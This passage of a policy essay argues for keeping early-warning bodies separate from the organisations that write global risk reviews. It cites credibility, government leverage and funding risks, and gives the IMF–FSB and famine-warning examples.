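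The argument for having separate organisations issue early warnings and write the risk review is mainly about credibility. Even a good alarm may be wrong 70 per cent of the time, and governments that had reacted to two false alarms might start to doubt the same organisation's careful work on sea-level rise. Knowing this, its leaders would be tempted to tone down the next alarm to protect the review. If governments also had to approve the review, as they do the IPCC's summaries, they could threaten to delay it to discourage an unwelcome warning. A funder angry about one product could also close both, so two organisations with different funders would be safer.

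On balance, it makes sense for a small warning team to use all the reviewers' evidence but decide for itself when to issue a warning, without needing approval from the reviewers or from governments. The example of the IMF and the FSB shows that this takes more than joint presentations, since Robinson found theirs consistent but not integrated. Where a specialist warning system already exists, as it does for famine, a global review would do more good by checking whether anyone had acted on that system's warnings than by adding its own.
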